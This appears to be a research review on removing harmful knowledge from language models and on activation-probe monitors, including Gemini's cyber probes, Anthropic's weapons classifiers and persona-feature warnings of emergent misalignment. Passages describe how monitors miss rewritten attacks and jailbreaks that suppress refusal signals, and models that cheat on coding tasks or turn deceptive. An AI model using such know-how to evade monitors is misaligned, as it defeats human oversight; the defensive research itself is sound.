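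Unlearning, the obvious way to remove harmful knowledge, can leave much of it in the weights. Distillation after unlearning is meant to address this. A developer suppresses the knowledge in one model, then trains a new model to imitate the first model's outputs. The new model can learn the first model's behaviour without inheriting the weights that still hold the knowledge. This works better when the outputs reveal less of the knowledge and when the developer trains more of the new model from scratch.

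A developer can direct hazardous knowledge into particular weights during training and delete those weights before release. Jin and colleagues did something similar with removable experts in Qwen3.5. But they also applied light unlearning to the remaining experts, so the model's low score on hazardous biology doesn't show that those experts contained little of the knowledge. A better measure would be how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the score back up, compared with a model that never saw the material.

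The simplest approach is to keep harmful material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. An attacker then has to train the model on the missing subject instead of reactivating knowledge it already has, as they could with a model that only refuses. Hossain and colleagues studied only refusal-based defences, so their negative results don't apply to filtering.

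Filtering should work best for harms that require specialised knowledge with few harmless uses. It is much less promising for hate speech, which requires little beyond ordinary language and some familiarity with prejudice. Malware falls in between, because it depends on programming skills that developers want the model to keep.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large-scale example of filtering by category. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in October 2026 after removing cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of hacking ability.

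Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over Kimi K3. Most of that improvement must therefore have come from the training Moonshot kept, most likely general coding. In this case, the overlap that limits removal is between a harmful ability and a useful one, rather than between two kinds of harm.

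The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more compute used for post-training. The model therefore probably began its new training with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data might have lowered the score further, but the model would still have learned to program.

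Moonshot's figures measure the ability to hack, not the willingness to help with hacking, and they cover no other category of harm. They also don't show how much fine-tuning on cyberattack material it would take to close the 9.5-percentage-point gap. Anyone trying to close it would start with a model that already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

The cuts could also disadvantage harmless users. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping organisations inspect their own software. Finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it.

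## What sharing implies for monitoring

A developer who can't remove a harmful ability from a model can still try to detect its use. A second language model could read every conversation, but that takes a lot of compute. An internal monitor uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token.

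### From activations to an alarm

To build an internal monitor, a developer chooses one or more layers and trains a probe on texts labelled harmful or harmless. When the model is in use, the probe scores the activations at each token, and the monitor combines those scores into one for the whole text. If that score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Averaging the scores is the simplest way to combine them, but it works badly on long texts. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of ten tokens, each with a score of 5, and every other token scores 0. The average is 0.005, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5, which is much easier to detect. But a long harmless prompt contains thousands of ten-token stretches, and any of them might score high by chance.

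Both problems appear in results from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts made up mostly of code:

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
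| Sum of the maxima of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

(The probes differ in other ways too, so the method of combining scores may not explain the whole difference.)

The threshold matters because real attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that flags 1 per cent of harmless requests will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on unrelated requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the threshold. The monitor can also pass a flagged conversation to a slower and more accurate classifier instead of blocking the answer.

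### One general probe or eleven category probes

Suppose a developer wants to cover the 11 categories that Park and colleagues used, and can accept false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless requests. If 11 category probes each flag 1 per cent, make their mistakes independently, and trigger an alarm whenever the highest score passes the threshold, the total is much higher:

> 1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.105

If 55 probes each flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests independently, together they would flag 42 per cent. To keep the total for 11 probes at 1 per cent, each could flag only about 0.09 per cent, which would require a stricter threshold and miss more attacks.

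Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and harmful requests score three standard deviations higher along their own category's direction. The threshold for each probe rises from 2.33 to 3.12 standard deviations, and the share of harmful requests that their category's probe detects falls from 75 to 45 per cent.

Whether one general probe would do better than 11 separate ones depends on how much the categories share. If they all lie along one direction, the 11 probes are copies of each other and raise the same false alarms, so their combined false-alarm rate needs no correction. If the 11 directions are at right angles to each other, a general probe that uses their average has a cosine of only 0.30 with each one.

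| Harmful requests detected, with 1% false alarms | General probe | 11 category probes | Either, on a new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Unrelated directions | 8% | 45% | 1% |

Real models probably fall between these rows, since the category residuals seem to add something to general harm in some categories and little in others. The clearest prediction is in the last column. A probe trained on some categories of harm should detect others that its developers never listed if the signal is shared, but should flag them no more often than harmless requests if the signals are separate.

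The direct test would be to train a probe on ten categories of harm and test it on the eleventh, with closely matched harmless prompts in both training and testing. Researchers have more often held out whole datasets, which can differ in style and source as well as in the kind of harm.

### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, come closer to that test, though with two very broad kinds of risk. They studied records of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or payment systems. An agent can produce harmful content, as a chatbot can, but it can also use a tool unsafely even when nothing in the conversation looks harmful.

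The comparison for harmful content uses 258 pairs of records with the same scenario and tools, in which the agent produced harmful material in one record and not in the other. The comparison for unsafe tool use has 180 pairs with identical messages and actions, which differ only in the description of the tool. In one pair, the safe version of a login tool has parameters called "username" and "password". The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and doesn't describe them, so the agent can't tell which one should receive the password.

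Jiao and Anderson first tested three guard models, separate language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked the harmful member of a content pair higher more than 70 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance on tool use. The guards' activations still contained information that distinguished the tool-use pairs. A mean-difference direction ranked up to 94 per cent of these pairs correctly in the guards and 98 per cent in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the ranking was close to chance, so the direction doesn't simply detect vague descriptions.

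In two general-purpose models, the directions for the two risks had a cosine near zero through most layers. Noisy estimates could also produce a low cosine, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each risk in half and computed a direction from each half. The two directions for the same risk reached a similarity of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, which makes noise an unlikely explanation.

They then used each direction to rank the pairs for the other risk, and accuracy was lower in all three guards. They repeated the comparison within a single benchmark because the two sets of pairs had come from different ones. This time they first removed the direction that separated all unsafe records from safe ones. The remaining signals had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

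This last result is weaker than it looks. Let a and b be the average shifts in activation for the 250 tool-use records and the 69 content records. If the researchers removed a difference in means, the kind of direction they used in their main analysis, what remains of the two shifts must satisfy:

> 250a′ + 69b′ = 0, so b′ = −3.6a′

The remainders then point in opposite directions by construction, which would push the AUROC on the other risk below 0.5 however much the two risks shared before the removal. Measuring how well each signal transferred before that step would be more useful.

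The near-zero cosine is also hard to apply to categories such as malware and hate speech. In the content pair that Jiao and Anderson print, the agent declines in the safe record and complies in the unsafe one, so the content direction may partly separate refusal from compliance. The tool-use direction may represent unclear instructions for the tool being called. It would not be surprising if a model represented whether the agent refuses separately from whether the tool's instructions are unclear. It is safer to conclude that a monitor trained on harmful content shouldn't be expected to detect unsafe tool use.

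### A detector for both risks

Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT that covers both risks. It runs the record of the agent's actions through a frozen language model and applies a linear probe to the activations at one layer. They trained it on six benchmarks and scored it with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms and weights the safe and unsafe classes equally. With Qwen3-4B, the single-layer probe scored 80.7 and a version that combined several layers scored 86.2, while the best guard model scored 62.3.

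A single probe can evidently use two separate signals. In one probe, 23 of the 2,560 input values produced half of the response to unsafe tool use but only 11 per cent of the response to harmful content. So even if a general probe works on every category in its training data, the categories may not share a direction.

Leaving each benchmark out of training in turn lowered the simple probe's average from 80.7 to 62.6 and the multi-layer version's from 86.2 to 65.7. The best guard scored 61.1 in this comparison. Most of TACIT's advantage therefore depended on training on examples from the same benchmark.

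### Unfamiliar data

Other general probes have lost even more accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that using larger models didn't prevent this. Their probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on one harmful dataset, detected only 0.5 and 0.4 per cent of the prompts in two others. On familiar data, where the probes were nearly perfect, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

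A probe can respond to a request's topic instead of what the request asks for. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes for five models had AUROCs above 0.99 on ordinary test data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 of the matched pairs. At their original thresholds, they flagged at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones.

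When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs in three of the models, they could make the distinction. The activations therefore contained the information, but the earlier probes, trained on broadly harmful and harmless prompts, hadn't learned to use it. Shah and colleagues' 55-probe detector, which averaged only about 0.65 accuracy on new data, may have had a similar problem.

More varied training data seem to help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) introduced a test in which a classifier is trained on 16 of 17 datasets and evaluated on the one left out. David and Fomin (2026) report in *Prompted to Discriminate* that AUROC falls by only 0.08 to 0.16 in this test. In their own experiments with 13 datasets, probes had AUROCs of 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen on sources left out of training. In Gemma the figure was 0.74, but it rose to 0.93 when they followed the user's message with an instruction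 to classify it.

The added instruction worked about equally well when the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify aligns the directions from different sources. The rest of the prompt can therefore affect how much harmful inputs appear to share. But their datasets cover jailbreaks and attempts to hijack a model's instructions, and a left-out dataset may contain the same kinds of harm as the others. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can rank new prompts well and still flag far too many or too few.

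*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for a general signal, though its target is broader than harmful requests. Its probes detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. They were trained on synthetic data and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world datasets not used in training. That makes them suitable for choosing which conversations a more compute-intensive classifier should check, although many high-stakes conversations are legitimate.

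### A monitor that fails along with refusal

A monitor is most useful when it detects harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, the probes that detected the most harm were poorly suited to this. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model wrongly refused. Using the activations just before the answer began, the probes detected 44 per cent of reworded harmful prompts, whereas the models refused 32 per cent.

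But those scores closely tracked whether each model refused. Part of the gain also came from unusually worded refusals that the automatic count had missed. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal will probably also lower the score of a monitor that reads that signal.

Probes at the end of the user's instruction, where activations mostly reflect harmfulness, detected fewer harmful prompts than the models refused. A developer can monitor either recognition of harm or refusal, but in these 15 models the recognition signal, though more independent of refusal, was less reliable.

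### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built monitors around particular categories of harm. Kramár and colleagues built probes only for cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Legitimate security questions are the hardest cases for such a probe, since they use much of the same vocabulary as attacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions. It missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten to escape detection.

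The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 8 per cent of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone.

Anthropic's monitor covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores both the request and the answer as the model writes it. The monitor smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual word can't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

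Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real conversations for a month, from December 2025. The probe passed 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The first version, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears from the first version's figure. The new system uses 3.5 per cent as much computation as the older design. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat it.

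Companies' use of category-specific monitors doesn't show that the categories have separate signals. Companies may have started with the harms they consider most serious, and a narrow monitor makes it easier to collect legitimate requests on the same subject for training. Neither team reports how its probe performs on other categories. Running the weapons probe on requests for malware or hate speech would be an easy way to test whether it has learned anything general.

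### Persona features as an early warning

Emergent misalignment calls for a different kind of monitor, one that checks the model during or after fine-tuning rather than checking each request. After identifying the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could give a warning. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. At 5 per cent, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero.

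"Early" here refers to the amount of bad data, not time. The copies with 5 per cent bad data might never have misbehaved, so a developer who treated every rise in the feature's activity as a warning might reject models that were fine. But the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive in other tests.

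Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could readily produce it, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Identifying which of the 100 mattered would have been harder without knowing what to look for.

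In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how early in finetuning a warning comes. They computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and tracked four models along these directions every ten training steps. Their monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the checkpoints with substantial misalignment and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the others. A monitor based on a single "evil" direction missed 3.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 25.5 per cent.

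The better monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the misbehaviour passed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than repeatedly testing the model's answers. It failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, because it measures change from the starting point.

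Results from this monitor offer some evidence that the warning signs carry over between kinds of narrow training. When Nghiem and colleagues left all three harmful-advice datasets out of its training data, it missed only 7.6 per cent of misaligned checkpoints. It missed 68 per cent when they also removed the dataset on extreme sports. But without that dataset, the monitor had few examples of serious misalignment to learn from in most of the models, so the increase may not mean that different kinds of training have separate warning signs.

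A developer can't rely on a model's self-assessment as a substitute for monitoring harmful behaviour directly. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that misaligned models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment along nearly perpendicular directions. Probes for self-assessment worked well across different fine-tuned models but didn't reliably detect harmful behaviour.

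A monitor for harmful requests would miss most emergent misalignment, because the requests are harmless. For example, the copy of GPT-4o that suggested robbing a bank was answering a question about making money quickly. Anthropic's monitor also scores answers, but bank robbery is outside the category it covers. A persona monitor can miss harmful requests, because a model can comply with a request for malware without becoming broadly misaligned. Both kinds of monitor may catch some jailbreaks, because the toxic persona feature also activates strongly on prompts that tell the model to play a character.
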